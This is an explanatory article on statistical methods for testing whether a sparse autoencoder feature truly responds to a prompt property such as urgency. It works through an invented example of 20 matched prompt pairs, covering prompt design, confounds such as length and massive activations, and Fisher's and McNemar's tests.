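# Testing whether a sparse autoencoder feature responds to a property of the prompt or only seems to by chance

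## What a feature's activation is, and where chance comes in

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a language model. It represents that state with a few active components from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and each component is a feature. Many features have a recognisable pattern. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is active on text in Arabic script, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the Golden Gate Bridge. People usually find such patterns by looking at the text on which a feature is most active, then label the feature. The label is a guess about what the feature responds to, and anyone who looks through enough features and text will find some guesses that fit by chance.

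In an invented example, a researcher suspects that one of the 16,384 features in a dictionary responds to urgent requests. She writes 20 matched pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in urgency, such as "I urgently need someone to check this contract" and "I need someone to check this contract". The feature fires on 17 of the 20 urgent prompts and on 4 of the 20 others. It fires on both prompts in 3 pairs, only the urgent one in 14, only the other one in 1, and neither in 2. The feature may respond to urgency, or she may have happened to choose prompts that make it seem to. The network behind these counts does nothing at random, so the role of chance needs some explaining.

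### From text to activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that each layer of the model updates in turn. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state at that token, written $x$. Each autoencoder is trained for one place in one model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. These are the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which works on each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both add to.

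In these models, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the pair above, the token "I" therefore has the same state in both prompts. The states first differ at the next word and can stay different to the end, so an urgency feature might be active on "contract" as well as on "urgently".

The encoder turns the state into one number per feature. For feature $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

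Here $w_i$ is feature $i$'s list of weights, one for each number in the state $x$. The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results, and $b_i$ is a constant. Their sum, called the pre-activation, is large when the state points in the direction of the feature's weights. The rule $\sigma$ then converts the pre-activation into the activation, which is zero or positive. A feature fires on a prompt if its activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero, on at least one of the tokens the researcher counts. She has to fix the threshold and the choice of tokens in advance.

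The decoder, the second half of the network, multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's own direction and adds the results to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts the weights until the rebuilt state is close to the original while few activations are above zero. It uses no labels, which is partly why McDougall and colleagues, like many others, call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for concepts that the language model itself may represent.

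Three versions of $\sigma$ are common. ReLU, which Bricken and colleagues used, keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to sparse autoencoders, zeroes everything below a positive threshold, and training finds a separate threshold for each feature. TopK, the choice of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at a token and zeroes the others; their code also applies a ReLU, so that no negative number survives. With four made-up pre-activations the rules give:

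| Rule | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 become |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.3 | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, but under TopK it also depends on the other features in the dictionary, which matters for testing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that a feature can drop to zero because others have overtaken it, even though the evidence for it is still present.

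### Why most features are silent on most text

Sparse autoencoders are trained so that very few features are active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained their ReLU autoencoders with a penalty that grew with the total size of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalised the number of non-zero activations directly, and with TopK the designer sets that number. *Gemma Scope 2* includes autoencoders the same size as the invented one, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used a set of them with 16,384 features each, of which 10 to 20, or about 0.1%, are active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

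A feature's firing density is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which its activation is above zero. This density varies widely between features. In one dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, densities clustered around two values, one token in 100,000 and one token in 10 million. Human readers could make sense of nearly all the features in the denser cluster but almost none in the sparser one, which Bricken and colleagues suspect is an artefact of training. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead by that standard. At the other extreme, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were active on more than a tenth of tokens.

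If 15 of 16,384 features are active on an average token, a feature picked at random is active on about 0.09% of tokens and fires on at most 0.9% of ten-token stretches of ordinary text. The invented feature fires on 4 of the 20 prompts *without* urgency, or 20%, so something in those prompts, perhaps the act of asking or the mention of a document, already activates it far more often than ordinary text would activate a typical feature. It fires on 17 of the 20 urgent prompts, which is far above 0.9%, but a feature for requests of any kind would also far exceed that rate. The relevant comparison for urgency is therefore between the 17 urgent prompts and the 4 non-urgent prompts on which it fires.

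### The same prompt gives the same activation

The weights of the model and the autoencoder do not change after training. Computing a feature's activation from a prompt uses only multiplications, additions and other fixed rules, with no random step, so running the same prompt again gives the same activation.

Running the same prompt again gives almost the same activation, but the final digits can differ because computers round, and the order of a sum affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order, or with the last two swapped, produces results that differ in their final digits even in 32-bit arithmetic. On one machine with one set-up, the order stays the same. A test in Thinking Machines' post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeated the same multiplication of two large matrices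 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. Differences appear when the set-up changes. For example, a server groups incoming prompts into batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the post's main conclusion that the load on a server, and with it the batch size, varies from moment to moment.

The differences are small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how far the internal state moves when only the batch size changes. In bf16, a coarse 16-bit number format that many people use to save memory, the state of a Gemma model moved by a median of about 0.5% of its length. A finer 16-bit format cut the movement nearly eightfold for a Llama and a Qwen model, and in 32-bit arithmetic on one type of processor those two models showed none. The movement had no consistent direction, so changing the batch size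 amounted to drawing new rounding noise. Such noise can push a feature across its threshold only if the pre-activation was already close to it. A researcher can guard against this by holding the precision and batch size constant, and can check for it by running her 40 prompts under a second set-up and counting how many change from firing to silent.

During training, BatchTopK, a popular variant of TopK, picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a feature's activation on one prompt depends on which other prompts are in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to replace this selection with a fixed threshold after training. Without this step, shuffling the prompts can change the counts, even without rounding error.

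True randomness enters when the researcher reads activations from text that the model writes. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software ordinarily draws one at random using some version of those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt are therefore different texts, with different states and activations. Having the software always take the most probable token removes most of this variation, but not all of it. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while a second run, on the same question in bf16, put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. The two answers differed from that word on. Yuan and colleagues also found that changing only the hardware and batch size could change the length of a reasoning model's answer by up to 9,000 tokens.

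In the invented example, the researcher counts only prompt tokens. The model generates no text, and nothing in the 40 results is random apart from rounding.

### The luck is in the choice of prompts

So the prompt always causes the activation. If the feature fires on "I urgently need someone to check this contract" but not on the version without the adverb, adding the adverb made it fire. In the one pair where the feature fired only on the plain request, adding the adverb stopped it from firing. No statistical test could make either conclusion more certain. But the researcher does not know how the feature behaves on the pairs she did not write.

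Those pairs and the ones she did write make up the population of prompts the claim is meant to cover, such as all short English requests for help with a document, each in an urgent and a plain version. The model's weights already determine the outcome for each pair. Suppose that across this population the adverb switches the feature on in 10% of pairs, through some quirk of their wording, and off in another 10%. Urgency then makes no difference to how often the feature fires. But in about one in ten random samples of 20 pairs, the adverb would switch the feature on in at least three more pairs than it switched it off in, and someone who saw only that sample might conclude that the feature responds to urgency.

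This is the sense in which a feature can "seem to respond by chance", and it explains why repeating the same prompts is useless. Ten runs of the 20 pairs produce 200 rows in a spreadsheet and information about 20 pairs, so counting the rows as 200 pairs exaggerates the evidence. (With randomly generated answers, repeats do teach something, but only about the range of answers to those particular prompts.)

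Rewording a prompt can switch a feature off even when the meaning stays the same. Huang and colleagues took texts on which a feature was active, reworded them without changing the meaning, and recorded how often the feature stayed active. In TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model, features that were active on at least half of the inputs nearly always stayed active. Rarer features, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in the narrowest dictionary and 58.5% of the time in the widest, which also allowed more active features per input. A researcher who only reran a single wording would not learn that a paraphrase switches such a feature off more than a third of the time.

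### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A statistical test measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the property makes no difference to the feature's activation in the population of prompts sampled. Taken exactly, this is nearly always false, because an extra word will shift almost any pre-activation a little. A usable null hypothesis is therefore about a stated quantity. For firing on matched pairs, it can be that pairs in which the feature fires only on the urgent prompt are exactly as common in the population as pairs in which it fires only on the other prompt.

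The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a pilot has five pairs of prompts, and in each pair the feature fires only on the urgent prompt. Under the null hypothesis, when the feature fires on just one prompt in a pair, that prompt is equally likely to be the urgent one or the plain one. The probability that it is the urgent one in all five pairs is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. Firing only on the plain prompt in all five pairs would have been equally extreme, so the p-value is $2/32$, or 0.0625.

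Before looking at the data, the researcher also chooses a significance level, often 0.05 by convention, and she calls the result significant if the p-value is no larger than that. She can then make two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and the significance level caps how often this happens. A false negative is a result that isn't significant even though the property does make a difference. False negatives have no automatic cap, and their frequency depends on how large the difference is and how many prompts she tests. The pilot's five pairs gave the most favourable result possible, yet the p-value was still above 0.05. A five-pair test of this kind therefore can't produce a significant result at that level, however strongly the feature responds to urgency. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is $2/64$, about 0.03, so a significant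 result becomes possible.

The arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the population. Prompts that a researcher writes, or has a language model write, are not a random sample of all requests in English. Even when the p-value is small, the result generalizes to a population closer to "pairs that this writer would have produced".

A p-value of 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis were true, there would be a 3% probability of getting data at least this extreme. People very often read it as a 3% probability that the result is due to chance, but that probability also depends on how plausible the label was to begin with. In an invented example, researchers test 1,000 labels at a level of 0.05, and 100 of the labels are right. If the tests detect 80 of the right labels and also pass 5% of the 900 wrong ones, 45 of the 125 significant results are false. That is 36%,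 although every one of the 125 has a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 500 of the labels had been right, the same tests would have given 400 true results and 25 false ones, or about 6% false.

### Three claims to keep apart

"This feature responds to urgency" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The feature fires more on prompts with the property than the luck of the sample explains.
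2. The property itself makes the feature fire, and not something that accompanies it.
3. The model uses the feature in producing its output.

A p-value accounts only for chance in sampling. Even if the 20 pairs gave a p-value of one in a million, they would not show what the feature responds to, because in pairs like the one about the contract, the urgent prompt also has an extra adverb and is one word longer. A feature for adverbs would fire on "I urgently need", and quite possibly on "I quietly need", and it could produce the same counts as a feature for urgency. Another thousand pairs of the same design would shrink the p-value further but would not separate the two explanations. To do that, the researcher needs different prompts, such as urgent requests without the adverb and calm requests with one.

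Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question, because an autoencoder is trained on the model's internal states and not on what the model then does with them. Bricken and colleagues concede that its features could in principle reflect "structure in the training data alone", with no bearing on how the network works. For example, urgent requests differ from calm ones in vocabulary and rhythm, and an autoencoder may learn that difference even if no later layer uses it. Both Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues therefore treat a feature's effect on the output as a separate claim, which they test by changing the feature's activation inside the model and observing how the text changes.

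## Building prompt sets that can answer the question

Most of what a test can establish depends on choices the researcher makes before she runs the model. She has to decide what counts as urgent, which requests her claim covers, what to compare them with, and which tokens to count. Any of these choices, made poorly, can produce a convincing p-value for a feature unrelated to urgency.

### Defining the property

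"Urgency" is too vague to test without a definition. People will disagree about whether "I need this by Friday" is urgent, or a plain request with three exclamation marks. A workable definition might be "the writer says or implies that a delay would cause a problem". It covers "my flight leaves in an hour", which contains no urgent-sounding word, and it rules out a sentence about an urgent care clinic.

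To test the definition, the researcher gives it to a second person along with the 40 prompts, shuffled and without the pairing or any activations. Suppose this person's labels match the intended ones on 36 prompts, or 90%. Half the prompts are urgent, so guessing would match about 50% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and full agreement scores 1. Here it is $(0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The researcher can use the four disagreements to see where the definition needs work.

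The labeller should not see the activations, because they can influence borderline decisions. A researcher who knows which 4 of the 20 plain prompts made the feature fire may reread them, notice that one mentions a deadline, and decide that it is urgent. She has no reason to reread the other 16. Three such decisions would reduce the false firings from four to one without any change in the feature.

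Labelling errors unrelated to the activations have the opposite effect. If 10% of the labels in each set are wrong at random, a true difference between 85% and 20% shrinks to one between 78.5% and 26.5%. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that annotation errors weakened the match between features and labelled attributes in image models. The match was also weaker for rare attributes. For example, so few birds in one dataset have purple underparts that the autoencoder had little to learn from. A test may therefore find nothing because the labels are wrong or because the dictionary has no feature for the property.

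### Naming the population

The example's population, short English requests for help with a document, is too narrow to support a claim about urgency in general. To make that claim, the researcher would also need emails, news reports and prompts in other languages. Her 20 pairs are narrower than her own definition, since they all express urgency by adding an adverb.

Before writing any prompts, a researcher can make the population concrete by listing its ingredients, such as ten kinds of document and ten tasks, and then draw combinations at random. This keeps her from writing only the requests that come to mind most easily, which may also be the ones that suggested the label. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) took a similar approach to grammatical number. Each block of sentences used two fixed nouns joined by "near", and making each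 noun singular or plural gave four versions. The study assigned 192 blocks before tokenizing them or examining any new model output. Only 600 of the 768 inputs met its alignment requirement. Such losses narrow the population to the surviving prompts, so the researcher should report them and, if one member of a pair drops out, remove the other too.

### Separate sets or matched pairs

The researcher could collect 20 urgent and 20 calm requests from real messages, which would show the many ways people express urgency. But urgent messages may also differ from calm ones in topic, length, politeness and punctuation, and a larger sample won't remove those differences because they exist in the population.

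Matched pairs hold the document, the task and most of the wording constant, so the two prompts differ only in the property and whatever else the edit changes. Pairs also reduce noise, because each urgent prompt is compared with its own match. But the prompts are artificial and cover only the edits the writer thought of.

A one-word edit can also change many of an autoencoder's active features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) placed nouns in the sentence "This is a ..." and then added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the bare noun were no longer active on that noun after adjectives were added, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. So a feature that differs between the two members of one pair may be reacting to the presence of an extra word. The researcher needs many pairs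 in which the feature differs in the same direction.

A researcher can also add a control edit, which changes the prompt but leaves the property alone. For example, "I also need someone to check this contract" is a control for "I urgently need someone to check this contract". Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea when altering features to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They counted a success only if the choice flipped when they copied feature activations from a sentence with a changed subject, and stayed the same when they copied them from a sentence with a different noun changed.

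Pairs are better for a first test of one feature. Researchers can then use separate sets of real messages to check whether the result holds beyond sentences they wrote themselves.

### Choosing the prompts without the property

The prompts without the property, or negatives, determine which rival explanations a test can rule out. Each kind in this table addresses a different one:

| Negative | What frequent firing on it would suggest |
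|---|---|
| Passages of ordinary text | The feature is active on text of many kinds |
| "I need someone to check this contract" | A request, or a mention of a document, is enough |
| "I also need someone to check this contract" | Any added adverb is enough |
| "The urgent care clinic opens at nine" | The word "urgent" is enough |

Ordinary text shows how often the feature would fire falsely in practice, but a feature that responds to any request would pass that test too. The other three rows contain near misses, which lack the property but share something with the prompts that have it. Near misses are harder to write but give better evidence of whether the label is right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) explains that a feature chosen because it separates reasoning from other text may fire only on a cue word that accompanies reasoning, a problem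 which a later section discusses.

The researcher needs a lot of ordinary text, which is easy to collect. If the feature fires on none of 20 passages, its true rate could still be quite high, because a feature that fires on 14% of passages would give that result about one time in twenty. If it fires on none of 1,000 passages, the corresponding rate is 0.3%.

### Turning many activations into one number

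The feature has an activation at every token, but the test needs one number per prompt. The four usual summaries are the maximum, the mean, the activation at the last token, and a yes or no for whether the feature fired. Two made-up prompts of eight tokens show how they can disagree:

| Activations | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
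| 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |

The feature responds more to the first prompt by maximum activation, but more to the second by mean or last-token activation. The two prompts are equal by the yes-or-no count.

Each summary measures something different. The maximum is the strongest response anywhere in the prompt, so a single unusual token can determine it. The mean reflects how much of the prompt the feature is active on, and how strongly. The activation at the last token helps show whether the feature is active when the model is about to answer, and the state at that token can draw on the whole prompt. The yes-or-no count ignores strength. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the maximum over each document and then reduced it to active or not, to compare how often each of 65,536 features appears in different collections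 of text.

No summary is best for every purpose. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared several on the internal states of a Qwen model, without an autoencoder. On a banking-text task, accuracy was 85% with the mean, 78% with the maximum and 34% with the last token. On next-token prediction, it was 54% with the mean, 26% with the maximum and 91% with the last token. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content. The researcher should choose the summary that fits her claim. She claims that the feature fires somewhere in an urgent request, so she should use the yes-or-no count.

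If she uses the mean, she must run the encoder on each token before averaging the activations. Suppose a ReLU feature has pre-activations of 2 and −4 at two tokens. Its activations are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. Averaging the two internal states first would give a pre-activation of −1, and the feature would seem inactive.

### The length trap

A longer prompt gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature is active on a share $d$ of tokens, and each token is independent of the others, the probability that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

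$$1 - (1 - d)^n.$$

| Firing density | Fires in a 50-token prompt | Fires in a 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 token in 100 | 39% | 99% |

A feature that fires at random on 1 token in 1,000 would thus appear to respond more to whichever set has the longer prompts. Features often fire several times in one passage and then not at all for a long stretch, so the true percentages are lower than these, but the error still favors the set with longer prompts.

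The maximum has the same problem, because the largest of 500 numbers tends to exceed the largest of 50. The sum over tokens, which *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used after keeping only the strongest features at each token, has it too. The mean can instead be lower for longer prompts. If one word produces an activation of 8 and the rest of the prompt produces none, the mean is 1 in an eight-token prompt and 0.016 in a 500-token one.

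The simplest remedy is to use prompts of equal length. If that isn't possible, the researcher can check the feature on the same number of tokens in every prompt, or compare urgent and calm prompts within narrow bands of length. Matched pairs nearly remove the problem. Adding "urgently" to the contract request lengthens it from seven words to eight, and if each word is one token, the random feature's chance of firing rises only from 0.7% to 0.8%.

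### Tokens to leave out

In many language models, a few of the numbers in the internal state become enormous at the first token of a text. Papers call these numbers "massive activations", but they are not feature activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they are hundreds or even thousands of times the level at other tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every item in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position. More than 98% produced the effect there but rarely did so later in a text, so the token's position causes the effect and its meaning contributes almost nothing. The large numbers arise in an early layer and last until near the end of the network, so an autoencoder trained on a middle layer receives them in its input.

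Full stops and line breaks can have the same effect. For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found the large values mainly on "Summer" and the first full stop.

Delisle and Tan showed this effect in TopK autoencoders they trained with 64 active features allowed per token. In three of their models, about 63 of the 64 features active on the affected tokens at least partly served to reconstruct a single direction, the one along which the states vary most. In a Llama model, 62 such features fired almost exclusively on the marker that opens every text. If the researcher counted that marker, each of those features would fire on all 40 of her prompts. A feature that responded to urgency but was also active on the marker would put all 20 pairs in the "both" category, and she would miss it. Punctuation can cause the opposite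 error. If urgent messages often open with a short sentence such as "Help." and calm ones don't, a feature for the first full stop could look like a feature for urgency.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models only. Delisle and Tan measured the share of all variation in the state that lies along that one direction, using different sets of tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first | Without the first or any special tokens |
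|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Special tokens are markers that the software adds, such as the one that opens a text. When Delisle and Tan ran the Llama model without its opening marker, dropping the first token reduced the share only from 98% to 91%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that the first position still has a special role in models with no opening marker.

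For models like Qwen, the researcher can also drop any token whose state is more than, say, ten times as long as the median. Delisle and Tan tried this cutoff on published autoencoders for a Qwen model. In one early layer, it removed 0.8% of tokens, and the variation that the autoencoder failed to explain fell from 102% to 24%. A figure above 100% means that the rebuilt states were less accurate than a constant guess, so feature activations on those few tokens are poor evidence of anything. The researcher has to apply the cutoff to both prompt sets and report how many tokens it removes from each.

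For chat models, the researcher must also decide whether to count the fixed template of markers that the software wraps around each message. The markers before the user's words have the same state in every prompt, so a feature that is active on them fires every time, and they should be left out. The states of the markers after the user's words can carry information about the request, and the last token of the prompt is usually one of these markers. Counting them is reasonable if the claim is about what the model has computed by the time it starts to answer. The researcher should then check that the autoencoder's training data included such markers. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual practice, even for chat models, was to join documents together and cut them into blocks of equal length. Li, Ye and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on whole conversations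 with the template in place.

Padding is a more ordinary source of error. Software that processes several prompts together adds dummy tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. An attention mask keeps the real tokens from drawing on the dummy ones, but the autoencoder still produces activations at the padded positions, so the researcher has to apply the mask again when she summarizes the activations. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an exploratory post about GPT-2, at first found almost no features specific to one of seven kinds of text, partly because its averages included padding. Leaving the padding out revealed such features for five kinds at layer 6 and all seven by layer 10. The post used only ten texts of each kind, so it does little more than illustrate the error.

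If the software pads on the left, position zero holds a padding token, so a rule that drops position zero removes that token and keeps the first real one. Running a few prompts alone and again in a padded batch, then comparing the activations token by token, will expose most mistakes of this kind.

### Deciding before looking

The researcher writes down her choices before she computes any activations:

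- the definition of urgency and the population
- the 20 pairs
- the counted tokens, which are all of the user's words except a word in first position
- the summary (fires or not) and the threshold (zero)
- the statistical test and the significance level (0.05)

Each choice left open makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher tried four summaries of the same activations and reported the best. If the four tests were independent and the null hypothesis were true, at least one would be significant 19% of the time. The summaries are related, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. If she needs data to set the threshold, she can use prompts that aren't part of the test.

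The list should also include the number of pairs. A significant result at 0.05 needs at least six pairs in which the feature fires on only one of the two prompts. If she expects half of all pairs to split this way, she has about a 39% chance of getting fewer than six with 12 pairs, and about a 2% chance with 20.

If she starts with a few pairs and adds more until the result is significant, she raises her chance of a false positive. Suppose she tests after 6, 9, 12 and 15 split pairs and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. Under the null hypothesis, she will get a significant result about 8% of the time, although each test alone has a false-positive rate below 4%.

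### The 20 pairs and a careless version

The results of the invented example fit in a table with four cells:

| | Fires on the plain prompt | Silent on the plain prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fires on the urgent prompt** | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| **Silent on the urgent prompt** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 4 | 16 | 20 |

She should keep all four cells, because the totals don't determine them. The same totals, 17 urgent prompts and 4 plain ones, could also come from 16 pairs where the feature fires only on the urgent prompt and 3 where it fires only on the plain one, or from 13 and 0. If all 20 pairs were built from one template sentence with a different document each time, they might carry less information than 20 separate pairs. The section on independent observations covers this.

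Now suppose she had skipped most of this planning. She takes 20 urgent emails of about 500 tokens from a support inbox and compares them with 20 calm requests of about 50 tokens. The feature she picks fires at random on 1 token in 1,000, so on average it fires on about 8 of the urgent emails and 1 of the calm requests. For those counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two separate groups, gives a p-value of about 0.02. She then rereads the one calm request where the feature fired, finds the words "by Friday" in it, and moves it to the urgent set. The counts are now 9 of 21 against 0 of 19, and the p-value drops to about 0.001 even though the feature fires at random.

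## Testing how often the feature fires

Once the researcher has fixed the prompts, the tokens to count and the threshold, she records only whether the feature fires on each prompt. This ignores how strongly it fires, which the next section covers, but it lets her calculate p-values by counting possible outcomes. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also reduces the activations in each text to one value before testing, but keeps more detail by using either the largest activation or the share of tokens on which the feature is active.

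### Separate sets: Fisher's exact test

Suppose for now that the 40 prompts came from two unrelated collections, 20 urgent requests and 20 plain ones. The feature fires on 21 of the 40. If urgency makes no difference, every set of 21 prompts was equally likely to be the set that made it fire. Fisher's exact test calculates the fraction of these sets that are split at least as unevenly between urgent and plain prompts as the observed set.

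There are about 131 billion ways to choose 21 prompts from 40. To end up with 17 urgent and 4 plain ones, she can pick the urgent prompts in 1,140 ways and the plain ones in 4,845, which makes 5,523,300 combinations. She also has to count the splits that favor the urgent prompts even more:

| Urgent prompts that fire | Plain prompts that fire | Ways |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 | 5,523,300 |
| 18 | 3 | 216,600 |
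| 19 | 2 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

The total is 5,743,720. Splits that favor the plain prompts by as much would have been equally extreme, so she doubles it:

$$p = \frac{2 \times 5{,}743{,}720}{131{,}282{,}408{,}400} \approx 0.00009.$$

Doubling works because the two sets are the same size. With unequal sets, software usually adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one.

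The test treats the total of 21 as fixed, although a new sample of prompts would probably produce a different total. As a result, it gives fewer false positives than the significance level allows. Very small sets can't produce a significant result. With three prompts in each set, even a perfect split has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1. With four in each, a perfect split gives 2/70, about 0.03.

Some work on sparse autoencoders compares firing rates without a significance test. To find differences between two collections of documents, Jiang and colleagues first selected up to 200 features with the largest gaps in firing rate, requiring a gap above 3 percentage points, then had a language model check the resulting hypotheses. But a gap of a given size can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the rates themselves. With 1,000 documents in each of two separate sets, firing rates of 5% and 2% give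 a p-value of about 0.0003, while rates of 23% and 20% give about 0.1.

Ratios have a similar weakness. For one of its rankings, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds 0.01 to both firing rates and divides one by the other. The urgency feature would score 0.86/0.21, or about 4. A feature that fired on one of 20 urgent prompts and no plain ones would score 0.06/0.01, or 6, and rank higher, even though its p-value from Fisher's test is 1.

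### Matched pairs: the exact McNemar test

The researcher's prompts come in pairs, and her test should use that. If urgency makes no difference, swapping the two results within a pair gives an equally likely outcome. A swap changes nothing in the 3 pairs where the feature fires on both prompts or the 2 where it fires on neither. Only the other 15 pairs, where it fires on just one prompt, provide evidence about which version makes the feature fire more often.

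As in the five-pair pilot, each disagreeing pair is a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. Fifteen tosses can come out in $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ equally likely ways. One of these has all 15 in favor of the urgent prompt, and 15 have exactly 14 in favor. That makes 16 outcomes at least as extreme as hers in the same direction, and another 16 in the other:

$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 15)}{2^{15}} = \frac{32}{32{,}768} \approx 0.001.$$

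This is the exact McNemar test, a type of sign test. It gives each disagreeing pair a plus or a minus and tests whether one sign appears more often than fair coin tosses would plausibly produce.

She expected urgency to make the feature fire more, so she could have planned a one-sided test, which counts only outcomes in that direction and halves the p-value. Two-sided tests are the safer default because her one-sided test could never have given a significant result for a feature that urgency reliably suppresses.

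### Why the larger p-value is the right one

The paired p-value is about eleven times as large as the one from Fisher's test, but it is the one to report because Fisher's test assumes that results on different prompts are independent. Two requests about the same contract share nearly all their words, so if contracts tend to activate the feature, it will tend to fire on both.

Only four sets of cells fit the totals of 17 and 4, and they give different paired results:

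| Both fire | Only urgent | Only plain | Neither | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0.004 |

Fisher's test gives 0.00009 for every row.

Pairing can also lower the p-value. Suppose the feature had fired on both prompts in 8 pairs, on only the urgent prompt in 6, on only the plain prompt in none, and on neither in 6. It would have fired on 14 of the 20 urgent prompts and 8 of the 20 plain ones, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11. The McNemar test gives 2/64, or 0.03, because in all six pairs where the prompts differed, the feature fired on the urgent one. In this example, some documents activate the feature regardless of urgency and others never do, and comparing within pairs removes that variation.

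In the actual example there was no such variation to remove. If the two results in each pair were unrelated, the feature would be expected to fire on both prompts in about 3.4 of the 20 pairs, and it fired on both in 3. Comparisons between language models usually gain much more from pairing, since models tend to get the same questions right. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

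The researcher can't know beforehand which test will give the smaller p-value, so she should choose by the design and not by the results.

### A less cautious version

The exact McNemar test's false-positive rate never exceeds the significance level, but it is often far below it, because only a few p-values are possible with a small number of disagreeing pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates the false-positive rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a significance level of 5%, the exact test's average rate was 2%, and only 0.9% in scenarios with 30 pairs or fewer.

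They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. For 14 against 1, that probability is 15/32,768, so the mid-p value is 17/32,768, or about 0.0005. Mid-p is not mathematically guaranteed to stay within the 5% limit, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios.

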